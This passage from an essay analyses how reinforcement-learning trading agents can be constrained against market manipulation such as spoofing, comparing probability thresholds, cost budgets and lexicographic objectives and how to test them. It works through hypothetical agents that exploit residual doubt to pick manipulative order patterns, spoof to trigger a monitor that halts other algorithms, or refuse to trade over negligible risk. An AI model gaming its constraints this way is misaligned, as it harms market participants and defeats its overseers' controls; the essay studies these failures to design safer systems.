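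The daily limit has the same structure. If 2% is an acceptable risk of manipulation, each of the 250 days is acceptable, but the year as a whole is not, because it has a 99.4% chance of containing manipulation. Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that no rule with a fixed threshold can permit some risky acts, forbid others that aren't certain violations, and also give the same verdict whether we describe the acts singly or as a sequence.

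An absolutist could apply the threshold to the whole sequence, so that each risk taken reduces the risk allowed later. Huemer objects with the example of criminal trials. If t is 1%, a court seems careful enough if it convicts only when the chance of innocence is at most one in 100,000, a thousand times lower than t. Yet over a million trials at that limit, about ten innocent people would be punished. Punishing at least one would be almost certain, so the threshold would forbid the whole system. It would also be odd if one jury needed stronger proof than another because its members had served before. A yearly limit for the trader has the same problem, because the choice of a year is arbitrary. A 2% limit each year allows an 18% chance of manipulation over ten years.

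Another reply is to judge each choice by itself. Tarsney defends this position, which he calls Minimalism, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. On this view, if it is permissible to shoot each skier, it is permissible to shoot both, whatever the combined probability. He accepts the awkward consequence that if the only available shot would kill both skiers with one bullet, it is forbidden, because it is a single choice with a 15.4% risk, while two separate shots with the same combined risk are allowed. For the firm, the answer would depend on how its choices are counted. Deploying a policy for a year is one choice with a 99.4% chance of spoofing, but deciding each morning whether to leave it running is 250 choices, each with a 2% chance.

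The threshold could instead limit the risk to each person. Shooting both skiers would then be allowed, because neither faces more than an 8% chance of dying innocently. Huemer objects with a wartime example in which the limit is 10%. Under this rule, a soldier may not shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant, but may have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, since each inhabitant faces only a 10% risk. A trading firm could similarly spoof every day in one of a hundred markets, picked at random each time, and participants in each market would face only a 1% daily risk.

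Huemer would give up absolute priority and assign a violation a large but finite weight W, so that a risk p counts as p × W. W is the penalty λ from the earlier sections. This avoids the paradox, but it implies that a large enough profit would justify a spoof. Lee-Stronach shows that absolutists don't have to give up absolute priority. They can rank the prohibition above all benefits, or hold that the value of the benefits levels off below the value of complying.

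None of these positions helps a firm that allows a limited amount of manipulation. The marksman doesn't know whether the skier is innocent, and the juror doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty. In the running example, there is no doubt about which action is "spoof", and the 2% is only the chance that the trader will choose it. When the random draw selects "spoof", the next order is a violation with probability 1, which is above any threshold.

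### How often, or how sure

A statement like "there is a 2% chance that our trader will manipulate the market this year" can therefore describe two different firms. One has given its trader a policy that manipulates in 2% of years, so δ measures how often the agent manipulates. The other has tried to build a trader that never manipulates but, after testing, still sees a 2% chance that it failed, so δ measures the firm's uncertainty.

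*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) separates randomness in the world from ignorance by specifying both the required probability that an episode contains no violation and the required confidence that the policy meets that standard. The probability deals with the randomness and the confidence with the ignorance, and more data can reduce only the ignorance.

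The two firms respond differently to further testing. The firm that allows a limited amount of manipulation becomes more certain that the rate is 2% and accepts it. The firm that is unsure whether its system manipulates either finds no manipulation and becomes less doubtful, or finds some and has a fault to fix.

### Remaining doubt as evidence of diligence

There is a good case that a firm helps itself by documenting its doubt about whether its algorithm manipulates the market. Nobody can be certain about a large neural network, so a legal standard that required certainty would rule out learned traders. EU rules already require firms to test their algorithms before use, and stating a confidence level makes the test result a claim that a regulator can check. Under an American rule that requires recklessness, a firm that looked hard for manipulation and found none has a reasonable defense.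 It also earns nothing from its doubt, unlike a firm that profits by letting its algorithm use a manipulation budget.

The evidence has limits, however. Diligence is no defence to a civil ban that depends only on an order's effect, though it can reduce the penalty. A written δ also proves that the firm foresaw the possibility of manipulation. And because the firm chose when to stop testing, deploying with a remaining doubt of 20% would suggest carelessness more than care.

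I think the most serious objection is technical. If the firm makes its confidence level a constraint in training, the optimiser can exploit the remaining doubt. Suppose the trader may use any pattern of orders that the firm is 98% sure is lawful. If there are 1,000 such patterns and the firm's estimates are accurate, 20 of them are manipulative. Suppose each of those 20 earns 10 a day and each lawful one earns 3. A trader that learns which patterns pay best will always choose one of the 20, even though the firm was right to be 98% sure of each pattern.

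Belzner and Wirsing use confidence both in training and in a separate verification of the finished policy. During training, their method gives more weight to reward when confidence that the policy meets the safety requirement is high, and more weight to safety when it is low. Only the verification would be good evidence of a trading firm's diligence. The firm should use δ as a pass mark that plays no part in the search for profit, and it should fail the policy for a single confirmed act of manipulation, because one act is enough to break the law.

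### How many clean days a test needs

Suppose the firm wants to be 95% confident that its trader manipulates on fewer than one day in 10,000. If the true rate were r = 0.0001, the chance of seeing n clean days in a row would be (1 − r)ⁿ, so the firm needs

> 0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 30,000

That is 120 trading years. Belzner and Wirsing's method gives almost the same answer. It starts by treating every possible rate as equally plausible, then runs the policy repeatedly and updates the probabilities according to whether each episode was clean, until it reaches the required confidence.

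The resulting standard isn't especially strict. A trader that manipulates on one day in 10,000 has a 2.5% chance of manipulating in a given year. To show that this chance is at most 2%, the firm would need about 37,000 days without manipulation.

Simulated days are cheap, so the number itself is no obstacle. The assumptions behind it are harder to satisfy.

The days must be independent. If the firm simulates 120 full years of the trader that draws once in January, it gets only 120 draws, and the probability that all of them come out honest is 0.98¹²⁰, or about 9%. The firm would then report with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.0001, although the trader's average rate is 0.02, two hundred times higher. For a policy with memory, the firm should count years instead of days.

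The firm must also count the versions that failed the test. If it trains 20 versions of the trader, each with a true rate of 0.0001, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 64%. If the firm keeps retraining until a version passes, the pass is weak evidence about the version it deploys.

Most importantly, the simulator has to match the market. The calculation bounds the rate of manipulation the detector finds on simulated days. It does not cover conditions missing from the simulator or methods the detector misses. Even if the simulator is accurate, the bound applies only to the average over all days. Suppose a crisis occurs on one day in 2,500, and the trader has a 10% chance of manipulating the market on a crisis day and never does so on other days. Its overall rate of manipulation is 0.00004, which still satisfies the bound.

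Finally, clean days can show that manipulation is rare but not that it never happens. Suppose a firm initially thinks it equally likely that its trader never manipulates or does so on one day in 10,000. After 30,000 clean days, the firm can be 95% sure that the trader never manipulates. If the alternative were one day in a million, the same 30,000 days would raise its confidence only from 50% to about 51%. To be confident that the trader never manipulates, the firm needs a reason that comes from the design, such as an action mask that removes spoofing from the trader's available actions.

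### What current algorithms guarantee

Most algorithms for whole-period limits rely on extra memory. A CMDP needs a sum of per-step costs, and the probability of at least one violation isn't such a sum. The designer can solve this by adding a yes-or-no flag to the state to record whether a violation has happened. Only a change in the flag is assigned a cost of 1, so the expected total cost equals the probability of a violation, and the problem becomes a CMDP with budget δ. Violations after the first therefore add no cost.

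Schmid and colleagues store the accumulated operating cost as well as the safety information. They prove that, under mild conditions, an optimal policy for their problem depends on nothing else from the past. To compute it for a continuous system, they divide the states into a grid and bound how much the resulting errors can change the policy's safety. The calculation requires a model of how the system moves. An engineer may have such a model for a small robot, but no firm has one for a stock market.

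*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* addresses the case where the transition probabilities are unknown. It assumes a finite number of states and actions and lets the policy depend on information about the run so far. Including a trader's recent orders in the state would make the number of states enormous.

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) describes a method better suited to sequences such as spoofing. The method labels whole runs and parts of runs, rather than individual states, as unsafe. It then uses these labels to estimate how likely each state is to belong to an unsafe run.

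A guarantee about the final policy may not cover training. Belzner and Wirsing point out that the standard multiplier approach ensures safety only once it has converged.

A designer can also combine a strict rule with a probabilistic one. *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Randour and Raskin, 2017) looks for strategies that meet one requirement in every possible run and a second with at least a given probability. "Every possible run" is slightly stronger than "with probability one". Someone who tosses a coin forever will see heads with probability one, but an endless run of tails is still possible. In a trading year with finitely many outcomes, the two conditions are equivalent once we exclude outcomes with probability zero.

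Berthon and colleagues study requirements on infinite runs of a known system, and some of their strategies need unlimited memory, so a firm couldn't apply the method directly to a market. It could still divide its own rules in this way, by first removing every manipulative action it can identify and then choosing, from the policies that remain, one with at most a 5% chance of losing more than a set amount of money in a year.

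## Ranking compliance above profit

Budgets and probability limits each need a number from the firm, either d or δ. A lexicographic objective needs only an order of priority. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. For the trader, there are two steps:

1. Find the policies with the lowest expected number of manipulative acts.
2. Among those, choose the one with the highest expected profit.

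In the running example, the lowest possible cost is 0, and only the honest policy achieves it, so the trader earns 750 a year. The honest policy would still be chosen if spoofing earned ten million a day instead of 10, because profit only decides between policies with equal cost.

### When the ranking matches a zero budget

If at least one policy has an expected cost of zero, step 1 keeps exactly the policies that a budget of d = 0 permits, so the two formulations have the same solution. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) illustrates this with a route to a target past a danger zone. A zero limit on risk and a lexicographic ranking both lead to the route around the zone, while a fixed penalty or a positive limit can lead to a shorter route through it.

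A zero manipulation budget and a lexicographic objective give different results when every policy has some chance of manipulating the market. Suppose a firm requires its trader to sell a large holding by the close every day, and even the most careful sale has a 1% chance of pushing the closing price to an artificial level. The zero budget then has no solution, so the firm learns that something is wrong with the task. The lexicographic objective still has a solution, with an expected 2.5 manipulative acts a year.

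Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, count this as an advantage because a designer may want the safest possible policy without knowing how safe it can be. That makes sense for a robot in a crowded room, but Article 15 bans manipulation outright. After step 1, the firm should check the lowest achievable cost and change the task if it isn't zero. Otherwise, it could deploy this trader without noticing that the cost was above zero.

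### How slack brings the budget back

Exact ties are rare when a program estimates costs from data. Two honest strategies might both have a true cost of zero but estimated costs of 0.0001 and 0.0003. Without some tolerance, the trader would always choose the first, however little it earned. Skalse and colleagues therefore define a version with slack ε, which keeps a policy if

> its expected cost − the lowest achievable expected cost ≤ ε

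In the running example, the lowest achievable cost is 0, so a slack of 0.02 a day allows every policy that spoofs with probability 0.02 or less. The most profitable of these is the policy that was optimal under the original budget. In general, a slack of ε is equivalent to a budget equal to the lowest achievable cost plus ε. A firm that says it puts compliance first, with a small tolerance, may therefore end up with the same trader as the firm with a manipulation budget.

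### Algorithms for ranked goals

According to Skalse and colleagues, researchers have studied lexicographic reinforcement learning since at least 1998, when Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári published an early algorithm. Skalse and colleagues extended it to modern methods and proved that their versions converge. One of their two families of algorithms estimates the value of each action separately for each goal. For the trader, Q₁ is minus the expected number of future manipulative acts and Q₂ is expected future profit. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

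1. It finds the action with the highest Q₁ in the current state.
2. It drops every action whose Q₁ is more than a tolerance τ below that.
3. From the remaining actions, it picks one with the highest Q₂, again within τ.
4. It observes the result and updates both estimates.

The algorithm also takes random actions, less and less often, so that it keeps learning about alternatives.

The tolerance τ applies to each action, whereas the slack ε applies to the whole policy. A spoof's Q₁ is one act lower than that of honest trading, so a τ of 0.02 rules it out, and the trader can't offset it with honest days. But if an aggressive order has a 2% chance of being manipulative, the trader can send one every day under the same τ, for an expected five manipulative acts a year. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total discounted shortfall in the top goal can be as large as τ/(1 − γ), which is 100 times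 τ when γ is 0.99.

Skalse and colleagues' proof that the algorithm reaches a truly lexicographic policy requires τ to be smaller than the gap between the values of any two actions, which a designer generally can't know in advance. It also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, so a trading agent would have to keep spoofing while it learned. They make clear that their algorithms guarantee a safe final policy but not safe training.

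The other family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly. It improves safety first, then improves profit more slowly while a Lagrange multiplier keeps safety within τ of the level already reached. The multiplier method needs a positive τ, so the algorithm starts with one and shrinks it towards zero, in effect solving a series of constrained problems with shrinking budgets. Even then, the guarantee leaves some slack, which depends on how well the neural network can represent the ideal policy, so a firm that specified zero slack might still get some.

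Skalse and colleagues tested three lexicographic algorithms against three constrained ones in simulated environments, with ten runs each:

- In CartSafe, an agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. All three lexicographic algorithms became quite safe. Two of them reduced cost more aggressively and earned less reward.
- In GridNav, an agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares, and at each step there is a 10% chance that it moves in a random direction. The safest agent was lexicographic but earned no reward. The other two lexicographic agents earned the most reward, with about the same safety as two of the constrained methods.
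- In Intersection, a car drives through dense traffic. Every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but they all still learned to reach the destination more often.

Skalse and colleagues describe the result in Intersection as failing gracefully, because the agents pursued their lower-priority goal when the higher one proved too hard. This would be a bad way for a trader to fail, because a trader that couldn't learn to manipulate less would go on to make as much profit as it could.

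### LexiSafe

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to learning from recorded data. Yang and colleagues assume that the data cover safe behaviour well, so a trading firm would need records with enough manipulation-free trading.

LexiSafe trains a single policy in two phases. The first reduces cost, and the second increases reward while a multiplier keeps expected cost below a threshold κ. The agent therefore doesn't have to keep cost as low as it was after the first phase. If κ were 0.02 for the trader, the ideal policy after the second phase would spoof with probability 0.02, as under the original budget.

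Yang and colleagues tested LexiSafe on twelve simulated robot tasks from the Safety Gymnasium and Bullet Safety Gym collections. They divided each cost by κ and counted any result below 1 as safe. LexiSafe was safe on all twelve. The table compares its average results with those of two competing methods.

| Method | Reward, Safety Gymnasium | Cost, Safety Gymnasium | Reward, Bullet | Cost, Bullet |
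|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

LexiSafe earned the highest average reward in both collections. But FISOR, which uses hard constraints, had a lower cost on all twelve tasks, so it would have beaten LexiSafe on each under a strict lexicographic ranking that put cost first. If safety only means staying within a budget, a trader allowed five spoofs a year would count as safe if it spoofed three times.

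A second experiment gives better support for training in phases. In a driving simulator with separate costs for crashes and speeding, Yang and colleagues tried ranking the two costs in both orders, with reward always last. Their method brought the top-ranked cost under its limit first, then the other, and then raised reward while keeping both within their limits. For comparison, they trained agents on a single reward with fixed penalties, but none of the crash penalties they tried, from 10 to 5,000 times as heavy as the speeding penalty, produced a satisfactory policy.

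### Why one reward can't express the ranking

A single reward can't express a lexicographic ranking in general. Suppose a designer deducts a penalty W for each act of manipulation. An order that adds G to profit and has a probability r of being manipulative is then worth G − rW, so the trader sends it whenever r is below G/W. If G is 7 and W is 1,000, the trader accepts any risk below 0.7%. A larger W lowers this threshold, but never to zero.

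In a fixed problem with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty works, as it did for a zero budget. Such a problem has a smallest positive risk and a largest possible gain, so the designer can choose a W that outweighs the gain even at the smallest risk. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. A market is neither known nor fixed, so a penalty that works today may be too small when a more profitable opportunity or a smaller risk appears.

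The underlying theory comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s gave four axioms for rational choice between gambles. If a person's preferences satisfy all four, a single number for each outcome can represent them, and the person acts as if maximising its average. Lexicographic preferences break the continuity axiom:

> If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

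Let A be an honest day that earns 4, B an honest day that earns 3, and C a day of spoofing. A random mixture of A and C ranks below B if it has any chance of C, however small, and otherwise it is just A, which ranks above B, so no mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying the other three axioms can still be represented by numbers, but each outcome may need a list of them, compared in order. His theorem doesn't fix the list's length. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough if there is one kind of unsafe outcome and any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Safe outcomes then get the pair (0, ordinary utility) and unsafe ones get (−1, 0).

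This differs slightly from the objective at the start of this section. Their model treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad, so it ranks policies by the probability of any violation, not by the expected number of violations. If a trader had to choose between one certain spoof and a 50% chance of 250, their ranking would put the 50% chance first, while a ranking by expected number would put the single spoof first. Both rankings put a clean policy first if one exists.

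Their comparison also explains why CMDPs behave oddly. A CMDP breaks both continuity and the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't reverse the preference between them. With a budget of 0.02, the firm prefers an honest day to a certain day of spoofing, which would exceed the budget. But if each option is mixed with a 98% chance of an honest day, the first is still certain to be honest, while the second has a 2% chance of spoofing, which fits the budget, and the firm now prefers the second. Lexicographic preferences break only continuity, and Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, in finite discounted problems with such preferences, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state.

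An infinite penalty does not solve the problem if every action available to a trader carries some risk of manipulation. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* gives the example of a doctor choosing between three drugs. All of them cure a deadly disease, but the chance of a fatal reaction is 20% for one, 1% for another and 0.000001% for the last. If a death has infinite disvalue, all three drugs have an expected value of minus infinity, and the doctor has no reason to choose the safest. The trader would likewise have no reason to choose the action with the lowest risk of manipulation.

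*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) assigns a reward of minus infinity only to actions that fall too far short of the best available one on the higher-priority goal, so at least one action always remains. The algorithm has to learn that goal before it can exclude actions. Its reward also contains slack, because a threshold sets how far short an action may fall.

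### A trader that refuses to trade

Suppose the trader can now stay out of the market, which earns nothing and carries no risk. Suppose also that each day of honest trading has a 0.001 chance of including a manipulative act. The table shows what the trader would do under each formulation.

| Formulation | What the trader does | Profit a year | Expected acts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 0.02 a day | Spoofs on about 1.9% of days, trades honestly on the rest | 783 | 5 |
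| Penalty of 100 per act | Trades honestly every day | 750 | 0.25 |
| Lexicographic, slack of 0.001 | Trades honestly every day | 750 | 0.25 |
| Zero budget | Never trades | 0 | 0 |
| Lexicographic, no slack | Never trades | 0 | 0 |

The strict lexicographic trader gives up 750 a year in profit to avoid an expected 0.25 acts of manipulation. It would give up the same amount if the risk were one in a billion. The safest agent in GridNav, which earned no reward, may have been in a similar position, since random moves made it risky to pass near unsafe squares.

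The penalty does best here because any value between about 7 and 3,000 is large enough to stop the spoofing and small enough to allow honest trading. A slack of 0.001 also works, but only because it exactly equals the risk of honest trading. If that risk were 0.0005, the trader could use the other half of the slack for spoofing.

This difficulty is an instance of Huemer's problem of risk for lexical priority, which arose earlier for probability thresholds. If any chance of a violation counts, the prohibition determines every decision. Huemer gives the example of a donor who thinks an artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of ordinary welfare. Art training has at least a tiny chance of producing a masterpiece from almost anyone, so the donor should give everything to art schools and nothing to the poor. Similarly, a lexicographic trader lets the smallest difference in the risk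 of a violation override any difference in profit.

Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), one of several replies from philosophers, claims that lexical priority can give satisfactory guidance under risk. Smith credits Lee-Stronach with proposing that we may ignore a risk if it is small enough. For the trader, that would mean counting a 0.001 chance as zero. The worry is that ignored risks add up, as they did for the daily limit. Over 250 days, a 0.001 daily risk becomes a 22% chance of at least one act.

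Smith's own solution is to decide which risks we may ignore by how abnormal the bad outcome would be, not by how probable it is. This fits trading fairly well. It is abnormal for an honest order to mislead the market because an exchange's data feed failed, but not for a policy designed to spoof on one day in a thousand to do so, even though the probability is the same. But a reinforcement learner estimates how often outcomes occur, and there is no obvious way to train it on how abnormal they would be.

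Another reply keeps ordinary expected utility but limits how much the lesser good can be worth. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can answer their critics this way. In Smith's example, the first headache has a disvalue of 1, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on, so no number of headaches is as bad as a death with a disvalue of 2. Smith objects that this values some people's pain less than other people's.

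That objection doesn't apply to a firm's profits, so the approach suits a trader better than a doctor. Suppose each manipulative act has a disvalue of 2, the first day's honest profit is worth 1, the second day's ½, and so on. No total profit could then justify an act that was certain to be manipulative. But if each day of trading carried a 0.001 risk of manipulation, that risk would have a disvalue of only 0.002, so the trader would work for nine days before another day's profit was worth less than the risk. If the value of profit declined more slowly, the trader could work all year. The designer would have to choose the rate of decline, which is no easier to justify than choosing a penalty.

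The firm may be able to avoid the problem if the 0.001 is the chance that an honest order will happen to mislead someone. Such an order isn't "likely" to mislead under Article 12(1)(a), so its cost should be 0. Trading then ties with staying out on compliance, so the trader trades. The American spoofing ban requires an intent to cancel, so honest orders don't violate it. Huemer considers a similar reply for absolutists, who could limit their ban to intended harm on the grounds that people know their own intentions. He notes that people can't be completely certain of their intentions. A firm has less insight into a learned policy than a person has into their own mind.

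Sometimes, though, the 0.001 is the chance that a flawed policy will send an order that really is likely to mislead. Correcting the cost signal doesn't help in that case, because the violation would be real. Article 15 prohibits that order but doesn't require every trader with a small chance of sending one to leave the market, so the strict ranking is more restrictive than the prohibition.

### One spoof that prevents two

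The ranking can also permit a spoof that the law forbids. Suppose a firm runs three trading algorithms, and a monitoring program suspends all of them for the day as soon as it detects a spoof. The two older algorithms will each spoof this morning unless suspended. The firm trains the newest to minimise spoofing by all three, and then to maximise profit. The newest algorithm could therefore spoof once, before the others do, to trigger the suspension and prevent their two spoofs.

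| What the new trader does | Its own spoofs | Spoofs by the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofs when the market opens | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trades honestly | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Doesn't trade | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The new trader spoofs once at the open because this prevents two spoofs by the older algorithms. It would do so even if the spoof earned nothing. The spoof is still manipulation, and the exceptions in the Market Abuse Regulation don't cover a spoof that prevents others. The firm could lawfully have prevented all three by switching off the older algorithms, but the trader couldn't do that itself.

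The philosopher Robert Nozick described this distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Someone who cares about rights might aim to minimise the total number of violations, or might accept a constraint against committing any. Nozick's example is a mob that will kill and burn unless somebody punishes an innocent person for the crime that enraged it. Someone minimising violations would punish the innocent person, but someone under the constraint would refuse, because an absolute prohibition can't be broken even to prevent other people's violations.

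A lexicographic objective gives the goal of minimising manipulation absolute priority over profit, but it is still a goal. Skalse and colleagues and Shakerinava and colleagues both mention Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as an example of ranked objectives. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Article 15 has no equivalent of the inaction clause. European law separately requires firms to control their algorithms and report suspicious orders, but a firm can't fulfil those duties by spoofing.

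### Counting only the trader's own acts

Counting only the new trader's own acts fixes this case. Spoofing now has a cost of 1, while honest trading and staying out both have a cost of 0, so the trader never spoofs. The other two algorithms still spoof, and the firm is still responsible for them. But if the firm trains all three this way, each has a cost of 0, so the firm's total is also 0.

Keeping "do not trade" available deals with a version of the problem that arises within a single trader. Suppose the trader has to sell a large holding within two days, and one manipulative sale today would avoid two tomorrow. It manipulates today because that lowers its expected total of manipulative acts. If it could keep the holding instead, its total could be zero, which no manipulative act could lower. The option has to exist in every state, including after a mistake. A trader that already has misleading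 bids in the order book also has to be able to cancel them, since doing nothing would leave them there.

Together, the two changes fix the problem in this case if the firm defines the trader's "own acts" carefully. If the firm counts only orders that the trader sends, the trader could provoke another algorithm into spoofing and profit from the result without adding to its own count. The firm should therefore also count violations that the trader causes, which requires the sort of causal model that Ashton found difficult to build. The firm should give no credit for violations that the trader prevents, because that credit made one spoof look better than two.

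However, because "do not trade" is always available, the trader will choose it whenever honest trading seems to carry any risk. Without slack, an estimated cost of 0.000001 a day would be enough to keep it out of the market.
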